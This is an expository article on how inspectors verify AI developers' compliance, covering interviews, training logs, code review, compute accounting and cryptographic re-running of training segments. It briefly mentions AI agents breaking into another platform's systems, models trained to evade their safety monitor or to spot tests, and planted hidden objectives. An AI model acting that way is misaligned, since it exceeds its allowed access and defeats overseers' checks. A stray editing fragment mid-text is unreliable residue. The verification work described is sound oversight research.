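# Inspecting AI developers: interviews, training records and code review as tools for verifying compliance

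## What a developer inspection is and what a training run leaves behind

In a developer inspection, an inspector questions an AI company's staff, reads the records of how it trained its models and reviews its source code, usually to find out whether the company has kept to a law, a contract or a public promise. The inspector may be a regulator's official, an expert in a lawsuit, an auditor or an independent research group. Most outside scrutiny of AI instead involves sending questions to a finished model and judging the answers.

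Suppose a company must notify a regulator before starting any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A training run is one continuous process of using data to compute a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a run's total FLOP measures how much computing it used. The European Union's AI Act already has a similar rule. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the law's compute threshold or comparable capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies can usually predict this, since such training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources in advance, according to the Act's preamble in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

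A regulator that receives a notice under the 10^26 rule can ask whether the figures in it are right, but it has nothing to ask about when a company doesn't report a run. The evidence of an unreported run is in the company's chip accounts, storage servers and staff messages, which outsiders can see only with the company's cooperation or some legal power over it.

### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes the stages of developing a large model. Developers first collect text, images and other material, filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, they feed this material to the model while a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model by showing it worked examples, rewarding the outputs they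 want, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model, a shortcut called distillation. They test the model along the way and train it further until the results satisfy them. Finally, the company releases the model to customers or uses it internally, and outsiders know least about internal use.

| Stage | What it typically leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Lists of sources and licences, filtering code, dated versions of each dataset, cached copies |
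| Pretraining | Experiment plans, chip reservations and usage accounts, settings files, code versions, step-by-step logs, checkpoints |
| Later training | Example sets, human ratings, reward definitions, outputs taken from other models, further checkpoints |
| Testing | Test questions, scoring rules, the model's answers, reports, approval emails |
| Internal use | Access lists, usage logs, instructions given to the model, incident reports |

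A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved partway through training. Together these files make up the training record. Staff also produce workplace records at every stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists request tickets, escalation threads, decision logs and board minutes among the things an auditor might ask for. Staff also remember a good deal that nobody wrote down.

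Commercial developers keep most of this private, so the best examples of training records come from open projects that publish theirs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from six successive training stages, along with the settings, data mixtures, code and test procedures. *SwaFlow* (2026) saved the full state of training every 20 billion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) and recorded the order of the data, so that anyone can regenerate the data used at a given step. A training transcript is a record complete enough for someone else to re-run parts of the training and compare the results.

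Marin, an open research project, has published an unusually candid account of training a model with 32 billion parameters. Its system logs the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements for every step, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Under Marin's guidelines, researchers should open each experiment file with a summary and a link to the online discussion of the plan. Marin describes a messy run in which the team began on four groups of chips, dropped to three at step 18,500 and moved to a different type of chip at step 21,010. Around step 80,000 the training became unstable. After two attempts to fix it failed, the team went back to the checkpoint from step 80,000 and changed the model's design. It later completed the final phase, found problems with the data, discarded the result and ran the phase again.

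Marin's total of about 6.4 trillion tokens for the finished model leaves out the discarded final phase, which used another 1.07 trillion, or roughly a sixth more. A company near a legal compute threshold could therefore be above or below it depending on whether the rule counts abandoned work. An inspector who saw only the finished model would not know that the abandoned work existed.

### Interviews, training records and code review

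Published proposals for inspecting AI developers combine several tools, each suited to a different kind of question. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections that use interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code review.

Interviews are most useful for learning what people intended and who was responsible for what, and for uncovering things the inspector does not yet know to ask about. An engineer can explain why a team dropped a safety test, or mention a project that appears in no document the company has supplied. The reliability of the answers depends on the witness's memory and honesty.

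Training records are best for establishing what happened in a run, including which data went into it, how many chips it used, when it started and what the developers changed along the way.

Code review means reading or analysing source code to learn what a system does. It is useful for questions about how a system works, such as whether a filter removes a certain class of document or what behaviour a training program rewards. Code is weaker evidence of what happened in a particular run, since the same program can run with different settings on different data. The release notes in *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which documents another openly released model, distinguish the code, which lets others repeat the process, from the saved logs, checkpoints and session records, which establish how the developers produced the actual model.

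Code can differ from what happened in a training run, as it did in Marin's discarded phase. One of its mathematics datasets contained questions from GSM8K, a standard test that the team meant to keep out of training. The team changed its code to drop the file, but the computing cluster already held a cached copy of the old dataset, and the model trained on that copy. A reviewer who read only the corrected code would have wrongly concluded that the test questions were absent.

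An inspector also needs the version of the training code that actually ran, matched to the dates and settings in the logs. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces the criteria of a transparency index that gives developers credit for releasing training code even if it differs from the code they used internally. That is reasonable if the goal is to help outsiders train their own models, but code that differs from what ran is close to useless for an inspection.

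### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside testing works well for some purposes. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran simulated audits and found that more queries and more computing helped the auditor more than deeper access to the model did when the task was to estimate how differently the model treats two groups of people. Queries suit this task because they sample the model's behaviour, which is what the auditor is measuring.

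Questions about how a model was trained are harder to answer. If a model recites a passage from a book, the book or a copy of the passage was probably in its training data. Failure to recite it is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models do not reproduce everything they have learned from. A forbidden training method may leave even less evidence. One of Marin's failed rescues used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. The team then returned to the earlier checkpoint, so nothing from that attempt survives in the final model. If a rule had banned that optimiser, questioning the model would not have revealed the breach.

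Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a dishonest company might recognise a tester's queries and give them special answers, though they think recognising tests may be difficult. Some hidden properties can also be found only with inside material. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data found an objective that its makers had planted, while a team restricted to ordinary queries did not.

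### Correctness and completeness

An inspection usually begins with a declaration, in which the developer tells the inspector about its models, runs, sites and practices. Baker and colleagues hold that a verifier must check both that a declaration is correct (what it states is true) and that it is complete (it includes everything the developer should have declared).

A company that reports five training runs with accurate FLOP figures but omits a sixth has made a correct but seriously incomplete declaration. An inspector can check any of the five figures against logs and chip accounts, but needs an independent total to detect the missing run. The most promising way to get one is to add up the chip-hours of all declared work, compare the sum with the capacity of the chips the company owned or rented, and ask about the difference. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They concede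 that it is technically difficult and that less demanding audits will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. The method also fails if the company has chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

A company that wants to keep something from an inspector can do so in four ways.

- It can refuse. The inspector at least knows that something is missing, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without adequate justification. A rule can also make the refusal itself an offence.
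- It can delay. Every postponement may have a plausible excuse, and meanwhile logs expire, staff leave and the company replaces the model in question.
- It can select, handing over genuine documents and leaving out the damaging ones. Each item then passes a test of correctness. Inspectors can respond by choosing their own random samples of logs and by comparing a company's private documents with its public statements.
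- It can falsify, for instance by doctoring logs or coaching witnesses. The danger for the company is that a training run leaves traces in many places, and a forger has to make all of them agree.

European law penalizes most of this conduct. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply with an information request (a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers) or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can also fine a developer that fails to provide access to a model for an evaluation.

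Redaction is the removal of passages from a report before publication. The inspector has seen the removed passages but readers have not, so they must trust the inspector's judgement that the omissions do not change the conclusions.

### Four ways in

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A copied set of model parameters is a stolen product and possibly a security threat, and training data may contain personal information. Professional standards entitle a company's internal auditors to all records, systems and staff, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that giving even them wider access to such assets brings its own risks. How much access outsiders get depends largely on the basis on which they enter.

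The weakest kind of inspection is by invitation, where the company decides whom to admit, for how long and what they can see. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working through seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact non-public information.

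A contract gives the inspector rights agreed in writing, perhaps covering repeated visits, payment and publication. Its value depends on bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and outside evaluators generally negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, so readers of an evaluation often cannot tell what the evaluator had a right to see.

Inspections authorised by statute don't need the developer's consent. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when information requests have not produced enough to judge compliance. The Commission can demand access for this, including to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it also demand access to model parameters and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's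 employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' activity.

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce documents, make witnesses available or open its data to the other side's experts, and can punish the company if it disobeys. The order is limited to what is relevant to the claims in that case, so an expert in a copyright suit may be allowed to examine training data closely but not to ask about safety tests.

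### Which rules an inspector can check

Even with generous access, some rules are much easier to check than others. Compute limits such as the 10^26 rule are among the easier ones because they set a numerical threshold, and a run of that size occupies so many chips for so long that purchasing, engineering and finance staff will all have records of it.

A duty to run a specific test before release is nearly as easy to verify. An inspector can check whether dated results exist, but may also need to confirm that the company tested the version it released.

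Rules about training data are harder to verify, and the stricter the rule, the harder it is. One example is a ban on training with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Baker and colleagues distinguish between a rule that covers 90 percent of a leading model's training data and one that covers all of it. Methods designed for large-scale computing could verify the first, but a company could break the second with very little computing. Inspectors who check only a sample of the data may miss a few forbidden files among billions.

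A ban on a training method, such as teaching a model to evade its own safety monitor, is even harder to verify, because a handful of employees could try the method on a few chips in an afternoon. Code review might find the program if it still exists, and interviews might find a colleague who heard about it, but an inspector who found neither could not safely conclude that nobody had tried.

Duties such as maintaining "adequate" safety practices are at the far end. An inspector can establish what the practices are and whether staff follow them, but judging whether they are adequate requires a standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet exist for the most advanced systems. Two competent inspectors could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a developer's practices are adequate.

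Legislators should not write only the rules that are easiest to check. A FLOP limit, for example, restricts dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Distillation can give a model some of a stronger model's abilities with a small fraction of the computing, so a company might stay within the limit in every run and still build the kind of system the limit was meant to catch.

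## The 2024 proposal for inspecting AI developers, and what interviews can do

Wasil and colleagues wrote their 2024 proposal for international agreements between governments that distrust one another, each of which would want evidence that the other's companies were following the rules. The violations they considered were training runs that exceed a FLOP limit or lack a licence, and data centres larger than the agreement permits. They drew up ten detection methods based on the literature on AI governance and arms control and on informal talks with specialists. They call this an initial step and did not try any of the methods on a company.

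The 2024 proposal groups the methods by whose cooperation each one needs. A government can use some on its own, and arms-control specialists call these "national technical means". Inspections need the consent of the inspected state. Tracking and reporting functions inside chips need an agreement on how manufacturers build the chips.

| Cooperation needed | Method | How a violator might evade it |
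|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite and heat imaging | Build underground, hide the cooling |
| None | Whistleblowers | Impose secrecy, keep the organisation small |
| None | Energy monitoring | Mask the power use, build inside a power plant |
| None | Customs data | Make chips at home, use older chips |
| None | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Inspected state | Data centre inspections | Hide hardware, doctor logs |
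| Inspected state | Chip factory inspections | Hide manufacturing capacity |
| Inspected state | Developer inspections | Conceal intellectual property, conceal code, move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Chip makers | Chip location tracking | Modify the chip, fake its location |
| Chip makers | Chip-based reporting | Modify the chip's built-in software, spread the training out |

In a developer inspection, an international team would confirm that the company runs authorised code and carries out its tests and safeguards properly. The team would also compare the company's practice with its safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. The closest precedent Wasil and colleagues found is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. The researchers concede that software is harder to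 keep track of, because a company can change or hide it quickly.

Of the three evasions in the table's entry for developer inspections, some are harder to counter than others. Concealing intellectual property looks much like ordinary business caution. Wasil and colleagues expect inspectors to accept limited access to protect trade secrets, and a company could use the same restriction to hide a forbidden training method. Concealing code is riskier for the company because a large training run leaves many other traces.

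Moving the work to an organisation that never registered as an AI developer is the most serious evasion, because inspectors could examine the registered company thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a company's declared projects with its financial records, and using whistleblowers to tell inspectors where to look. But a whistleblower has to come forward, and a determined violator might cut employees off from the authorities. To counter this, they propose that officials regularly meet staff in person, an idea they credit to Mauricio Baker.

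### Monthly interviews and resident auditors

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
These meetings would be semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a prepared list of topics but can pursue an unexpected answer. *Understanding Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Through Semi-Structured Interviews* (Wasil, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) is a separate paper on the idea. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues included the interviews in a plan for the US government, under which an agency would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers regularly, for example every month. They suggested two candidates for this role, the AI Safety Institute, as the government's model-testing body was then called, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

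The interviewers would ask which of the company's AI capabilities are most impressive and which are most worrying for national security. They would also ask about the company's safety plans and safety culture, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

The proposal was meant to provide early warning. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company uses an AI system to automate its research until nobody can control the process. A few employees see the danger but do not know whom to contact. The executive order then in force required developers to report planned training and the results of formal safety tests, but if a researcher noticed something alarming during development, outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone. A monthly interview would give the researcher an occasion to mention it.

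An inspector checking compliance would need narrower questions, such as which jobs used more than a thousand chips last quarter and who approved them, which runs the team abandoned, and who has left the team since the last visit and where they went. The last question is meant to detect work moved to an unregistered organisation, since a company that moves a project will probably have to move some of the people who understand it.

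The interviewing agency would see the answers first. In the preparedness paper, Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official may hear a serious report and not know where to send it, or that a senior official may not understand why it matters. They propose a dedicated office that would alert the president's national security advisers.

Employees will care at least as much about whether their managers see their answers. The agency could withhold names and give the company only its findings, but that protects a witness poorly when only a few people knew a fact. Interviewers can make witnesses harder to identify by talking to many people, including some with nothing to report, and by looking for a document that establishes the same fact before raising it with the company.

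AI researchers do talk to outsiders under such protection. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers explained how they would protect participants' anonymity, then questioned each for 40 to 60 minutes. The participants included at least seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. But the interviews covered expectations and policy, and a researcher who will speculate about the future to an academic may still refuse to tell an official about a breach.

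The preparedness paper also proposes resident auditors, who would work inside a company, attend its meetings, interview staff regularly and have privileged access to security-relevant information. The model comes from nuclear power. According to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. A resident learns what normal work looks like, and so is more likely to notice when a team stops coming to meetings or a large job has no obvious owner. But a resident may grow too friendly with the people they inspect, and a company will worry about an outsider who sees its secrets every day. Scher thinks that having companies keep records and hand over selected ones on request is easier but gives weaker evidence.

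### How an answer becomes evidence

One person's statement that a company followed the rules is weak evidence by itself, but it becomes more useful when the inspector can check it against other sources.

The simplest check is to compare one person's account with another's account of the same event. The inspector interviews people separately, before they can confer, and asks each to describe the events in order. Honest witnesses disagree about dates and minor details, but if one remembers a meeting where a safety test was cancelled and another, who was supposedly there, remembers no such meeting, the inspector has a specific question to resolve.

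Documents are a stronger check than interviews because the company usually created them before anyone expected an inspection. Investigators in older industries already use both. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes nuclear investigators who interview key staff one to one and read the plant's operating logs and safety procedures. American air-accident investigators can question staff and have full access to flight logs and maintenance records.

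Interviews also lead inspectors to further records. An engineer may mention a project's nickname, a private message channel or the storage folder where the team kept its failed experiments. The inspector can then ask for that item by name, which makes it much harder for the company to hand over only harmless documents. Such leads are probably the most valuable thing an interview can provide, and the witness does not have to accuse anyone or even know that the detail matters.

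A worried employee can speak more safely in an interview that everyone has to attend than in a call to a hotline, because nobody has to explain why they met the inspector. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported on a government-commissioned study that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. Official company answers can leave out such views. The policy commentary *send them in* complains that lawmakers who write to AI developers receive replies that the company's own employees soon disavow.

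### Detecting lies

Inspectors should not expect to be able to tell whether people are lying by watching them. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 206 earlier reports, in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying, without special equipment. The judges were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the true statements.

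Suppose an inspector with that level of skill interviews 100 employees, five of whom are lying. The inspector would catch two of the liars and wrongly suspect about 37 of the 95 honest employees. The resulting list of 39 suspects would be almost useless, and acting on it would do great harm to innocent people.

Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would still treat weak signals as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology might help, but they left it off their list of research priorities because governments could easily abuse it.

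Interviewers are much better at judging whether someone is lying when they already hold evidence and choose carefully when to reveal it. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). They taught the technique to half of a group of 82 police trainees. Each trainee then interviewed one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth about a staged theft. Trained interviewers asked for the suspect's account and asked questions relevant to the evidence before disclosing it. Guilty suspects who didn't know what evidence the interviewer had were more likely to contradict it. The trained group judged 85 percent of the suspects correctly, and the untrained group 56 percent.

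It was a small laboratory trial with little at stake for the suspects, so the 85 percent figure may not carry over to engineers with lawyers and careers to protect. The technique also requires true evidence that the witness does not know the inspector has, so inspectors would need to read a developer's records before holding the interviews.

### Two engineers and a job log

Suppose a company subject to the 10^26 FLOP rule declares a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP that ended on 1 March. The inspector has obtained the computing cluster's job log, which lists each task, its dates and the chips it used. One entry, labelled "testing", covers 32,000 chips for 36 days from 4 March. If each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the job used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the job was further training of the same model, and the law counts that as part of the run, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the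 company should have given notice.

The inspector interviews two engineers separately on the same morning and does not mention the log. Ines, who led the training team, says that training ended on 1 March and that the chips were then used for testing. Tom, who keeps the cluster running, complains that failed machines woke him several nights in March and that the big job had to restart from its latest checkpoint each time. This is odd, because testing does not change a model's parameters, so the team would have no reason to keep saving checkpoints. The inspector asks Tom where he recorded the failures, and he names a queue of repair tickets.

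The inspector waits until this point to show Ines the log entry. She may explain that the team was training the model further on longer documents and that everyone called this "testing" because it was an experiment. That could be an honest misunderstanding about where a training run ends. If she insists that the job only tested the model, the inspector can request the repair tickets and the checkpoints. If the parameters differ from one checkpoint to the next, the job was training the model.

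If the inspector had started with the log, Ines could have described a long series of tests that matched it. If the company had deleted the entry before handing over the log, Tom's bad nights might have been the only sign of the job.

### Two reports on interviews and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible. They estimate that either could be ready in less than a year, while many technical methods need years of research. They also expect both to be effective, partly because they are flexible. An interviewer can ask whether a company is following a loosely worded safety commitment, but a technical device may be able to confirm only a narrow claim about a model. Scher and Thiergart would hold the interviews on neutral ground, guarantee the witnesses' safety,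 and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues agree that interviews and whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents. They treat them as two of six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could in principle verify compliance if fully implemented, but they call the effectiveness of both "unclear". A whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices can lie.

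Their caution fits the evidence better. Neither report describes a trial of interviews at an AI company, and the research on lying gives no reason to think that interviewers could verify compliance without records to check the answers against. Scher and Thiergart's high rating is for feasibility, and an interview programme could be set up within a year and still detect no violations.

Scher's 2026 paper lists eight mechanisms for finding covert projects, in descending order of priority. Whistleblowers come first, interviews fourth and lie detection seventh. One reason to rank whistleblowers above interviews is that they can reveal a project that no inspector suspected, while an interviewer has to choose the right people to question. But an interview forces an employee who would never call a hotline to tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. If lying to an inspector is an offence, some employees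 will decide that keeping the company's secret is not worth the risk.

Money may persuade others to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts the total since 2010 at more than $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues' verification paper cites a case in which three people who reported misuse of customer funds by the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. An AI agreement might produce no fines, in which case its members would have to pay rewards from their own budgets. Fear could also motivate insiders. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes whistleblower protections partly because people working on a secret project might be frightened of what they are building.

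Whistleblowers can be mistaken, biased or dishonest, as Wasil and colleagues point out, and many see only a small part of a project. Inspectors can use a whistleblower's claim as a starting point and test whether it is true.

### Objections to interviews

A company can coach its staff, but Baker and colleagues say inconsistencies may still reveal a violation. Coaching works best on questions the company expects, so an interviewer should also ask about details nobody would think to rehearse, such as who was on call or which machines failed. Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a joint statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher thinks a highly competent violator could defeat this, but an interviewer could still question each signatory about the statement. None of these techniques works well against a witness who has learned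 to say "I don't remember", and the inspector then has to rely on the records.

Confidentiality agreements are a more immediate obstacle. In a 2024 open letter, *Right to Warn*, which the preparedness paper quotes, former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They added that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A statute can solve much of this problem by providing that no contract prevents an employee from answering an inspector. An inspector who enters by invitation cannot override these agreements and should get a written waiver from the company before the first interview. Otherwise staff will have to guess what they may say, and most will be cautious.

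Company lawyers will often want to attend interviews, with some reason, because an inspector can bully a witness or stray into unrelated trade secrets. But a lawyer who works for the company will tell it what the witness said. Scher's safeguard against misconduct, letting a researcher's home country oversee the interview, creates the same problem when that country is the suspected violator, as United Nations inspectors learned when they questioned Iraqi scientists. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. This may reassure the inspected side about the questioner, but it doesn't stop an observer from reporting back. It would be better to give the witness an independent lawyer, whom the company may pay but cannot instruct, and to keep managers and company lawyers out.

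The most difficult objection is that a small, loyal team could keep a secret. Baker and colleagues respond by citing the number of people that developers publicly credited for well-known models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies counted contributors in different ways, and the lists probably omit many other people who could notice a violation, such as data centre technicians and suppliers' staff. Keeping several hundred people quiet is difficult, but these figures come from openly developed commercial products. A company with something to hide would use as few people as it could and tell most of them very little. The reply also applies only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, the scale Baker and colleagues set out to cover. Scher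 cites an estimate that developers needed at most the equivalent of eight high-end chips to work out about half of the new techniques behind two leading models. Two or three people could do work of that size without telling anyone.

Automation weakens the reply further, since AI companies are trying to hand over more of their engineering and research to AI systems, which are not paid and do not confide in colleagues. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could skip or undo that training, but someone would have to do so, and an inspector could interview that person. If one trusted executive could do it alone, interviews would offer little protection, and inspectors would have to rely on chip accounts and on re-running parts of the training.

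## Checking training records by re-running parts of them

Training is a computation, so an inspector can check a training record by repeating some of the work. The inspector loads a checkpoint the company saved, feeds in the data the company says came next, and checks whether the training program produces the company's next checkpoint. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the published methods repeat a random sample of it. Before repeating any training, an inspector can use simple arithmetic to look for false declarations.

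### Do the declared numbers add up?

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, roughly two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute how to adjust the parameters. A company that declares a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has therefore declared about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The inspector can compare this with the chip log. If the log lists 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 per second and needs 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, to finish the run. If the log covers only 30 days, at least one of the declared numbers is wrong. If it covers 80 days, the company needs to explain how it used the other four weeks of chip time.

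A dishonest company can exploit the word "useful" by understating how fast its chips actually run. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they never reach their theoretical maximum, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training software on H100s used about 40 percent of that maximum on one eight-chip machine but only 27 percent on six machines. Suppose a company's chips each run at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but it tells the inspector 3 × 10^14. The declared run will seem to need 69 days instead of 52, and the company can use the other 17 days for a secret run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third the size of the declared one.

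An inspector could catch this by timing a short stretch of the training on the same kind of cluster. Predicting the best achievable speed from a description of the program and the chips would take fewer resources, but Baker and colleagues list such prediction as an unsolved problem.

### Committing to the record in advance

Two papers from 2023 set out the basic re-running method. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit) describes a system governments could use to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) develops and tests ways to check which data a company used. In both, the company keeps a training transcript containing the code and settings, the data in the order the program used it, and checkpoints from throughout the run.

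Both papers also use hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files of any size. Changing one letter of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A company that gives an inspector the hash of a checkpoint reveals almost nothing about the checkpoint, but cannot later substitute a different one without the inspector being able to tell.

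Combining the two proposals gives a procedure like this:

1. Before training, the company gives the inspector hashes of its data, code and settings.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hands over the hash of each.
3. After training, the inspector chooses some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The company supplies the data for those segments and the checkpoints at either end, and the inspector confirms that they match the hashes.
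5. The inspector re-runs each segment and measures how far the result is from the declared checkpoint.
6. The inspector confirms that the last checkpoint is the model the company actually uses.

The company has to hand over the hashes before it learns which segments the inspector will choose. Otherwise it could prepare convincing files for those segments alone. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the company handed over its hash, so the inspector re-runs the segment to test whether the file was accurate.

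Choi and colleagues add a rule about how a company sets its seed, the number a program uses to generate the model's random starting parameters and the random order of the training data. A company that could pick any seed and any data might search for a combination that makes a false record end at the right model. Under the rule, the company must compute the seed from the hashes of all its data, plus a short number it chooses so that it can run more than one experiment. Changing a single character in one document therefore changes the seed and reshuffles the entire dataset.

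A simpler trick is for a company to declare one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the previous one ended, which might keep every declared run below a FLOP limit. Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from random parameters that the inspector can regenerate from a public procedure and a short seed.

Companies will not want to hand their data and parameters to an outsider. Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The company brings the real files there, the inspector's programs compare them with the hashes and re-run the segments, and the inspector takes away only the results.

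### How many segments to re-run

In the example above, 1,000 segments would each contain 15 billion tokens and represent about 75 minutes of training. Suppose 20 of them are false and the inspector re-runs 100 chosen at random. Each false segment has a 90 percent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.9^20, or 12 percent. The inspector therefore has about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is 10 percent.

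| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 10 re-runs | With 100 re-runs | With 300 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a record that is false in many places but poor at finding a single small falsification. It also requires a lot of computing and storage. Re-running 100 segments takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy 500 chips for 104 days. The company also has to store the checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser data needed to resume training, 1,000 checkpoints would fill about 2.4 petabytes. Shavit expects companies to be much more willing to give up 1 percent of their computing than 20 percent.

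Choi and colleagues found a low-compute way to choose which segments to re-run. A model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Each checkpoint should therefore show the largest advantage on data from the segment immediately before it. The inspector can measure this by running the checkpoint on a small sample of that data and on some text held out of training. Testing 1 percent of the data this way and checking the seed takes about 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training.

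Researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In one simulated fraud, they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. The parameters jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. Adding invented checkpoints to smooth over the jump didn't hide the fraud, because they lacked the normal pattern of memorization. The test also detected when the company had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

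The memory test did not detect undeclared data, because an inspector cannot test a model's memory of documents they don't know about. Re-running the affected segment did reveal the additions, even when they made up only 5 percent of it. Large additions also made the parameters move unusually far, so an inspector can use this to choose which segments to check, but a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that their method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations (which lawyers look for by searching the training data itself) or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

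The rule about seeds also depends on the data existing before training begins. In reinforcement learning, much of the data is created during training, as the model produces outputs and the program rewards the good ones. This gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in later training.

### Why honest re-runs don't match exactly

The inspector could demand an identical checkpoint if computers did exact arithmetic, but AI chips round almost every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding this to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

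Donaghy and colleagues explain that a chip may split a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combine the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed and treat numbers very close to zero differently. Many training programs have a "deterministic" setting that gives the same answer every time on one machine, but another type of chip may still give a different answer. These tiny differences grow as training continues.

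The inspector therefore has to allow a tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the re-run's final parameters and the declared ones, then divide it by the average distance the two versions moved during the segment. If the two versions moved 100 units on average and ended 2 units apart, the error is 2 percent. The inspector compares this with the errors that honest repetitions produce. The inspector will accuse honest companies if the tolerance is too tight and miss some cheating if it is too loose.

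### Attacks on proof of learning

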